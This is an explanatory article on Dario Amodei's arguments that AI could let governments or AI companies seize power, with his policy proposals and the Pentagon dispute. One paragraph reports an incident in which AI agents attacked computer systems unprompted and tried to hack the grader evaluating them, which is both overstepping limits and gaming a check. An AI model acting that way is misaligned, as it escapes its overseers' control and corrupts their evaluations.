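# Dario Amodei on AI and the concentration of power, including by AI companies

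## How does Amodei think AI could let a few people seize power?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to making money. Since at least 2024 he has argued that AI could let a government, or a few people inside one, seize power and keep it permanently, and he extends this warning to AI companies.

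Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI might do for medicine and poverty. He was gloomier about politics. He saw no strong reason for AI to favor democracy as he expected it to favor health, and he thought it likely to give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He proposed that a coalition of democracies get well ahead in AI and bargain from strength. By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was worried about the democracies too. In it he sorts the dangers of AI into five kinds. The third is misuse for seizing power, and his section on it, "The odious apparatus," is the fullest statement of his view.

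### A country in a datacenter

Amodei's argument depends on his definition of "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, including to order materials and give people directions. It can complete tasks that take weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

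He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser on the day such a country appears. Its 50 million inhabitants think ten times as fast as anyone else. He set the exercise in about 2027 but said the real event might come considerably later.

When Amodei discusses seizing power, he assumes that the geniuses in his imagined country work for whoever controls them, though people in real countries have views of their own. He treats the chance that AI might act against its controllers' wishes as a separate danger. The assumption matters because an AI that refused the orders a decent soldier would refuse would restore the check he fears losing.

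### The people a ruler needs

A dictator needs police, and sometimes soldiers, to enforce his rule. Amodei's central point is that these people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, so even a harsh regime has to stay roughly within what they will tolerate. If obedient machines did their work, that limit would disappear. The regime would also be extremely hard to overthrow, because the usual way out is for its enforcers to desert, and the machines could not.

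The army is his clearest example. Soldiers follow orders but can question or refuse an unlawful one, as Amodei said in remarks that Business Today (2026) reported in March. If a president who had lost an election ordered troops to clear the capital, the order would pass through generals and captains to soldiers, and it could fail at any level if enough people refused. If autonomous drones replaced the troops, the order would go directly from the president to the software. Amodei described an army of ten million drones controlled by a very small group of people, or even one leader. In the essay he describes the fear as having too few "fingers on the button."

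The danger depends more on how few people are needed to operate the weapons than on how many weapons there are. Ten million drones with ten million pilots would be much like any other army, because the pilots could mutiny, whereas a swarm that one officer steers by voice needs only that officer's consent. In October 2025 Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that drones were still largely under remote control. He thought it would take decades before war moved faster than people could think, but he expected competition to push militaries toward handing control to machines. The United States is among the countries moving in that direction. SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build swarms that take spoken commands, DroneXL (2026) reported, and a US Army program is moving toward buying drones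 in bulk.

Human refusal was a weaker check than the argument might suggest, since the worst regimes of the twentieth century found all the executioners they needed. But it has mattered when people have tried to seize power. In Moscow in August 1991, elite units balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI also wouldn't eliminate the need for other people, because somebody has to build the drones and keep the datacenters running, at least until robots can do that too. These objections still leave the claim that AI could let a group small enough to meet in one room seize power.

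Some readers think Amodei's point is too narrow. In a reply titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argues that rulers would stop needing the public not only for enforcement but also for new ideas, economic growth and military strength. The reasons democracies have tended to win could then disappear without anybody staging a coup. Amodei discusses part of this separately, under the concentration of wealth.

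### Four tools

Autonomous weapons are one of four tools that Amodei thinks tend to favor autocracy, though he grants that some of their uses are legitimate. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of drones, controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated across the world by an even more powerful AI. The swarm could beat any army and follow every citizen of the country that controls it. Ten million drones would be too few to follow every American, since there would be only about one for every 34 people. A regime without billions of drones would need surveillance to choose whom to follow.

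Amodei imagines AI that can break into any computer system and make sense of what it finds. Secret police have always been able to collect more than they could read, but a powerful AI could read all of it and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. The government could find pockets of disloyalty as they formed. thezvi remarks that if an AI could break into every computer in the world, eavesdropping should be rather far down the list of worries. That is a fair point about what the AI could do, but identifying opponents is still a large part of holding on to power.

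Propaganda could win over people who would otherwise have to be controlled with weapons and surveillance. Amodei cites cases of "AI psychosis," in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, and of people who form romantic attachments to AI companions. If today's models can do that, he reasons, a much stronger model with years of information about each person could persuade many people, perhaps most, to adopt any ideology its owner chose. He thinks it would be dramatically more powerful than anything TikTok could do. This argument is the weakest of the four. His examples involve only some chatbot users, and his only evidence that AI could persuade most of a population is the expected growth in the models' ability.

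The last tool is strategic advice, from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck." A country of geniuses could plan a ruler's diplomacy, military campaigns and economic policy, and work out how best to combine the other three tools. It would probably also think of methods that Amodei hasn't. Human advisers can do some of this, but they can also resign or talk to the press.

### Who might do it

Amodei looks for actors with the most access to AI, the most political power to start from, or a history of repression, and he ranks four of them by severity. He leaves out terrorists and criminal gangs. He fears the destruction they could cause, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, which favors actors who are already strong.

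Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power. He reasons that China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is also autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state, which has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's northwest. Amodei adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The magazine Current Affairs calls his division of the world into democracies and autocracies childlike and "Manichean," and blames it for driving an arms race. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own citizens and does not make that state a threat to others. According to thezvi, the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will abroad.

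Both objections apply mainly to Amodei's argument about conquest. They weaken his argument about repression at home much less. On that risk, his ranking of the Party first is hard to dispute, since it combines advanced AI with a surveillance system already in use.

Amodei's second concern is democracies that compete in AI. He wants them armed with it, within limits, because he sees no other way to hold off the autocracies. He compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army for policing. Such rules hold partly because breaking them on a large scale would require many people to cooperate. AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the rules and the norms that support them. Amodei notes that safeguards in some democracies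 are already eroding.

Amodei's third concern is non-democratic states that host large datacenters. Most of these states have no company that trains frontier models, the most capable kind. But companies from democracies often build datacenters there, and a government could seize the buildings along with the country of geniuses running inside. It could then use the AI but could not develop a better one. Amodei worries about this less than about China, and mainly where the datacenters are very large.

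Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, which thezvi finds "curious." They control large datacenters, train the models and know best how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Amodei admits that it is somewhat awkward to say this as the head of one. He ranks them last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. The exception he names is using their products to brainwash their customers.

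The point about legitimacy is sound enough, but the one about infrastructure is weaker. A state's infrastructure consists largely of people, such as police, soldiers and clerks, and Amodei's main argument is that AI can do their work. If he is right, a company's disadvantage shrinks as its models improve. The company is then restrained mainly by the law and a government strong enough to enforce it.

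### Would anything stop it?

Amodei is not sure that the threat of nuclear retaliation would protect a country from conquest by drones. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, manipulate the people who run the weapons, or disable the satellites that watch for launches. An attacker might also bet that no government would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, or might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to respond.

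Amodei concedes that none of this may prove feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to take the risk. Scharre is also deeply worried about AI and nuclear weapons, but his concern is the instability that comes from building AI into nuclear systems rather than a disarming strike. Amodei's bluff and gradual takeover scenarios are harder to dismiss than the submarine hunt, since neither requires a technical breakthrough against the arsenal itself. Nuclear deterrence has also never protected people from their own government, because a president who sends drones into the capital also commands the missiles.

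Another hope is that defenses will keep pace with attacks. Drones can fight drones, cyberdefense will improve along with cyberattack, and there may be ways to make people resistant to propaganda. Amodei replies that these defenses will work only for a side whose AI is as good and as plentiful as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on who has powerful AI and how much of it. This is convincing for drones and hacking, where machines fight machines, but less so for propaganda. A law that forbids ministries and companies to manipulate people through chatbots needs courts willing to enforce it, but it may not need powerful AI.

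Amodei fears that one country could gain a runaway advantage in AI, which would upset any balance that safety depends on. Each generation of AI can help to design and train the next, so the leading country may be able to increase its lead. If the speed of progress depended only on how good a country's AI already was, a rival that started a year behind would stay exactly a year behind. But progress would accelerate, so that one-year delay would mean a larger and larger gap in capability, until the leader had weapons the follower could not counter. The follower can shorten the delay by copying, and the leader can lengthen it by limiting the follower's resources. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China largely for this reason.

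The loop has already begun. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next models, and that AI might be building its own successors within one or two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. By June, Amodei was writing that AI produced most of the code at the major AI companies, and that government action lagged at least a year behind the technology.

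But code is only part of the research. If programming is half the work of building a model, and AI does nine-tenths of the programming instantly, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to choosing experiments and waiting for results. Amodei himself notes that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job. And if the major companies all have the loop, none of them gains a lead over the others just by having it, although together they could still pull ahead of another country's companies. Even Amodei's picture is too static for thezvi, who expects a country of geniuses to start improving itself immediately and the point of no return to come before anyone has spent years living alongside it.

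Even if several powers each had a country of geniuses and none could beat the rest, Amodei argues that each could still crush its own population, as the rival empires that divide the world do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People without powerful AI could do little against a ruler who has it, however evenly matched the rulers are. This is the best of his replies because it follows directly from his argument about soldiers and police and doesn't depend on guesses about submarines.

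The 2026 scenario fits poorly with Amodei's earlier hopes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined everybody carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. It would give dissidents advice that no dictator could block. The dissidents in the 2026 scenario have no such AI. Somebody outside would have to get it to them past the censors, and even in 2024 Amodei expected that to work only if democracies controlled the most powerful AI.

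## What checks does he propose on governments?

Amodei would use outside pressure to restrain autocracies and domestic law to restrain democracies. He wants to deny the Chinese Communist Party the hardware that powerful AI requires, because other countries cannot pass laws that bind the party. He thinks democracies should have that hardware, but that new laws should limit how their governments use it.

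### Keeping chips from autocracies

Training a frontier AI model and running copies of it both take enormous numbers of advanced chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and he said democracies should not sell either to the Chinese Communist Party. He compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making the best chips in quantity and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years, so export controls would have to hold only for a while.

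A shortage of chips would also limit the damage from theft. A spy who copied a trained model would save China the cost of training it, but China could run only as many copies as it had chips for.

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that a virtual country of 100 million AI geniuses could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on intelligence. He thought a nation three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He credited much of the American lead to export controls, the legal limits on selling technology such as chips abroad. He wanted the United States to tighten them and its allies to match them, and he called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Anthropic's paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028 also traces the democracies' lead in computing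 power partly to the controls. The policy benefits Anthropic commercially because it leaves Chinese competitors with fewer chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to run the controls. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and share its economic benefits. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, while making it steadily less attractive to stay out. It would probably have the most leverage over non-democratic states that host large datacenters, because they depend on imported chips.

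The Current Affairs objection, that an autocratic state is not necessarily an aggressive one, applies directly to this plan. The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need capable AI for their defense but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks what abilities such a lead would give China, since drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan before the lead became permanent.

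Amodei answers, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. His claim is about what China could do, whatever it now intends. Governments are right to plan for what other countries could do, because intentions can change faster than armies can. But China's government can reason the same way about the coalition, so Bauschard's warning about provocation is harder to answer than the point that autocracies may be peaceful.

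A coalition strong enough to contain China would itself be a concentration of power, and countries outside it would have no vote. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governing them cannot be left to the coalition alone. The institute proposes that a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations, have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

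Amodei replies that the coalition would consist of sovereign states, each governing its own affairs, and that ideally the whole world would join. Domestic safeguards would also limit what members could do to their own citizens. This only partly answers the objection. The members would have some leverage over one another, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using Dutch machines. But Amodei proposes no procedure for disciplining a member that breaks the rules, and the case most likely to require one is a United States government that breaks them.

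### Slowing down

In January Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, fundamentally untenable. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, the autocracies would keep going. He thought the democracies could slow down only slightly, using the time gained by the chip controls. In February 2025 he had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He added that the plan might be futile.

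By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

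He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Trying to do so would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers had plenty to study in the models of 2026, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean that training halts. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

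1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

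The plan still depends on the chip controls. According to Bauschard's account of the essay, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only for as long as their companies' lead over Chinese projects. A one-year lead would allow at most a year's delay, and using all of it would leave no margin for error.

Amodei continued to reject anything resembling a permanent stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei told CBS that a complete ban would give up medical breakthroughs, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of the interview. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." He proposed a law with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.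 The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) noted that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors.

Six days later he went further, writing on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if there were a truly global and verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it." International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as rating the chances "very low." He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies regulating their own companies. Chip controls, better security at the laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) would hold China back enough to make that feasible. He expected China to slow itself somewhat too, because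 AI threatens the Party politically.

Amodei's position has changed, but less than the headlines suggest. In both December and January, he made any slowing depend on what China does. But he turned a slight moderation into a main aim of policy, and a pause he had called undesirable into something to attempt. In November, he had given three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A global pause would remove only the first reason.

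Some critics think the slowdown is far too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

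This disagreement depends on how long it takes to make powerful AI safe. If it takes a year or two, chip controls might provide most of that time. If it takes a decade, no plausible lead will be long enough, and an agreement with China becomes necessary. Amodei wants to pursue that agreement without loosening export controls, but the controls could give China a reason to bargain or a reason to refuse. The US and China did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents while controls were in force, but a hotline requires China to give up very little.

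### What democracies may do with AI

Amodei argues in his January essay that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He applies this rule to the four tools he fears. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people entirely illegitimate. He sees autonomous weapons and strategic advice as harder cases, because a democracy could need them to defend itself.

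A government that monitors or indoctrinates its whole population is treating the public as the enemy, which is what Amodei objects to in autocracies. A drone swarm, by contrast, might stop an invading army, and a democracy that refused to build one could lose to an autocracy that did. So he asks for extreme care with these weapons, and for enough people to share control that a handful cannot use them alone.

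The rule is clear at the extremes but vague in between. Governments usually describe surveillance as protection against terrorists or spies, which is also defense, so the rule depends heavily on what counts as "mass" surveillance. Amodei doesn't think existing law settles the matter either. He wrote that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. He said he would support new civil-liberties laws, or perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

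### Four proposals

In June Amodei made the rule more specific, with four ideas for the United States. He proposed that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the judiciary could hold an "off switch." Designers could also train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority, either instead of the off switch or in addition to it.

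Letting a judge switch off military drones would restore some of the protection lost when drones replace soldiers who could refuse orders. But the judge would have to find out in time, and a swarm might complete its mission before a court could convene. Weapons trained to recognize unlawful orders could refuse them immediately, but anyone able to retrain the weapons could also remove that safeguard. Using both safeguards would be better than using either alone, provided that the people who give the orders do not also control the training.

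Amodei also proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police. He sees a legitimate case for using them against a foreign invader but no justification for using them on Americans. The ban would keep police departments from buying such weapons and officials from getting used to them. However, a leader attempting a coup would ignore it, and drones bought to defend Taiwan could also fly over Chicago. Protection against a coup would therefore depend on being able to switch the drones off.

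The third proposal would close the data-broker loophole. Americans give a lot of information to private companies, such as their internet providers, and under current law the government can buy it and analyze it in bulk for surveillance and policing. The loophole is older than AI, but AI makes it matter much more. This proposal is the most practical of the four because it requires no new technology and concerns something agencies can already do. It would not stop the government from recording conversations in the street, because the government would be collecting that information itself rather than buying it.

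Finally, Amodei wants any person or organization facing adverse government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is allowed to use in that action. If a tax agency used a powerful model to build a case against a small business, the owner could use an equally good one to respond. This is the only one of his four proposals that would give citizens some of the power that AI provides, instead of just limiting the state's. He suggests basing the right on due process, the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so the business owner would need one of the other two. The right would also bring AI companies customers, and it would not help people who did not know the government was investigating them.

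None of the four deals with propaganda or the "virtual Bismarck," although Amodei had called propaganda a bright red line in January.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Before Amodei published these proposals, Anthropic had tried to impose two similar limits by contract. It supplied Claude to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and had loosened its terms for national security work. But it still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's account. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wanted its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" and ordered the change in January 2026. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

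The ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than Amodei's own rule, which allows such weapons against foreign enemies. In his public statement refusing the terms, he said that these weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Better models could remove that objection, but not his objection to surveillance. "Any lawful use" includes anything Congress has not forbidden, such as analyzing bulk data bought from brokers, so the contract imposed some of the limits that he later asked Congress to impose.

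Hegseth announced on February 27 that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a security finding that restricts the use of a company's products in defense work. He made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement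 law. Judge Henderson dissented.

Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the decision as support for Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The technology trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), called the ruling troubling because it widened the conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

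On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

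Apart from the legal questions, there is a serious charge that a private company was overruling an elected government. Nobody elected Amodei, and if only two or three companies make the best models, they could use their contracts to determine which lawful operations an army can carry out. A military that has built Claude into its systems also can't replace it quickly. Amodei accepts much of this and responds that Congress should set the limits. The June proposals would put much of what Anthropic wanted into law.

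Congress had not acted by February, however, and somebody had to decide in the meantime. Anthropic's refusal did not overrule the Pentagon, which was free to end the contract and hire a company that would accept "any lawful use." An elected government is not entitled to a particular company's product. The designation did more than end a contract, because it also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. If a secretary can do that over a disagreement about terms, other suppliers have a strong reason to keep their objections to themselves. Amodei's argument about soldiers is that people should be able to refuse to do what they object to.

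The hardest test of Amodei's deference to Congress would be a law that expressly allowed the surveillance Anthropic forbids. Congress has not passed such a law, but if it did, he would have to give up the red line or admit that he did not want Congress to have the last word.

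## Why is he uneasy about AI companies making the decisions?

Even before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei told an interviewer that he was uneasy about people in his position having so much power.

### In his own words

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei said. "Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and gave that as a reason for regulating it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves.

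In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. The next month, he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath on Kamath's podcast that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading these companies. He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident." *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental* (Angelo, 2026) reported the remarks.

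In his June essay, Amodei wrote that companies have sometimes grown powerful enough to capture the state or to behave like one, citing the Gilded Age in the United States and the East India Company in Britain. The East India Company raised its own army and ruled much of India, while the American railroad and oil magnates had no need to govern because they could buy influence over the people who did. An AI company today looks much more like the magnates. Amodei concluded that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and that each needed checks.

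By September, Amodei was telling CBS's *Sunday Morning* that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to be building AI (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). But he didn't want to give control of it to Washington either, saying one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could (The News International, 2026, *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI*). He preferred a combination of elected governments, though he balked at the phrase "handing over" and suggested "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance."

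Over those ten months he remained uneasy and kept calling for regulation, but his view of who should oversee AI companies changed. On *60 Minutes* he asked for regulation but said little about who the regulator should be. By June he wanted checks on the government as well, and by September he wanted several governments to share the oversight. He had feared governments all along, but during those months one of them had labeled his company a security risk and forced two of its models off the market. He did not say which governments would take part in this "joint governance" or whether they could overrule Anthropic.

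### What the companies hold

Amodei distrusts AI companies because of the datacenters, models, expertise and daily users they already have. A government that wanted them would have to buy or seize them. A company with a "country of geniuses" could also use it for several months before anyone outside knew it existed.

AI companies are already using some of this power. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and it chose which organizations could use the model to secure their software. That was probably the right decision, but it also meant that Anthropic's executives were deciding who would be safe from cyberattack.

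Amodei argues that ordinary corporate governance is a poor check on this kind of power because it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent familiar abuses such as fraud. Shareholders can sue managers who steal from them. But if the managers used a chatbot to turn its users against a politician who wanted to tax the company, the shareholders might well benefit. They would then have no reason to use their legal right to object, and nobody else with a reason to object would have that right.

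Competition helps a little, since customers who distrust one chatbot can use another. But Amodei expects the number of competitors to stay small, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. In an August post on X, he said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, though he added that this was very different from only one or a few companies surviving (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He thought that open models, which anyone can download, were only a partial answer, because people still need computers to run them.

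### Wealth as power

In the January essay, Amodei describes a slower route to this kind of control, without brainwashing or drones, in which a few people become so rich that they effectively set government policy. John D. Rockefeller, the richest man of the Gilded Age, had a fortune equal to about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei noted that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, with most of AI's economic effect still to come. If powerful AI arrives, he could imagine AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on their products together taking in about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, with some of their owners having trillions each.

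Anthropic's growth makes these numbers more plausible than they may have seemed in January. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, Kahn reported, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025 but only about 2% of $3 trillion. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and at roughly $1.75 trillion on November 19, its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press. That is nearly 6% of the value Amodei imagined for the whole group. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market," meaning all the sales it could in principle compete for. No company wins its whole addressable market, but Amodei was warning the public about fortunes on this scale while his company was offering investors a share in them.

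Other people's fortunes have grown too. Angelo cites an estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the wealth of American tech billionaires in 2025. That year, Tesla's shareholders also approved a pay package for Musk worth $1 trillion. Musk's fortune is evidence that one person can now surpass Rockefeller in wealth, but it is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because he made most of his money from cars and rockets.

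Amodei's deeper worry is that AI could make most people economically unnecessary. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. Workers can strike, and a government that wants tax revenue has to keep its taxpayers reasonably content. If AI can do nearly all the work, ordinary people lose this leverage even if they keep their votes. The argument closely resembles the one about soldiers, with employees in place of troops. He also thought that money and politics were already too entangled. Datacenters provide a substantial part of American growth, which gives the government a reason to be lenient with the companies that build them, and he saw those companies growing reluctant to criticize the government.

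Oil states offer a partial test. Rulers who can live on oil revenue need their people's labor much less, and many of them have ignored their people's wishes. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That suggests people's leverage matters less where strong institutions exist before the oil revenue does, which is a reason to build such institutions soon.

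He proposes taxes and philanthropy as remedies. In January he favored a more progressive tax system, perhaps including taxes aimed at AI companies, and warned billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one designed by a mob. In June he suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give each citizen some investments. He wants the rich to revive the philanthropy of Rockefeller and Carnegie, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

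Of these, capital accounts fit his argument best. A basic income would keep people fed, but a government that no longer needed their work could cut it. A share of ownership in the economy would be harder to take away. Philanthropy does the least for the balance of power, because the donor decides where the money goes, and deciding where to give $800 billion is itself an exercise of great power.

### From disclosure to testing

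Regulation is Amodei's main remedy for the power of the companies, and he has asked for steadily more of it. Until 2026 he mostly wanted transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and test results and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and early in 2026 SB 315 in Illinois. At the time, he doubted that legislators could write stricter rules without targeting the wrong dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary policy, where he thought following a fixed list of requirements could easily mean spending 95% of the effort on things that turned out to matter very little.

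By June 2026 he believed the dangers were clear enough, mainly because of what Mythos Preview had shown about hacking. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it, and the agency can ground the aircraft later. Under his proposal, a qualified outside evaluator would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers:

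- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. The evaluators could be government staff or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents. Amodei added that even this might be too weak if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. In his November outline for legislation, he kept the testing and added limits on the pace of development and evaluators embedded in the companies.

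None of the four items on the list covers a company using AI to gain power. A model could pass every test and still be very useful for lobbying or for nudging users toward its owner's politics. A rule about releases also doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. The embedded evaluators come closer to addressing the problem, because they would work inside the company and might notice it. The aviation proposal would make companies accountable to someone, which is valuable, but it deals with accidents and misuse by customers.

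### Rules and discretion

That same month, the government showed that it could already take a model off the market. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which had gone on sale three days earlier. The models returned on July 1. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" for early government access to new models and said it imposed no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

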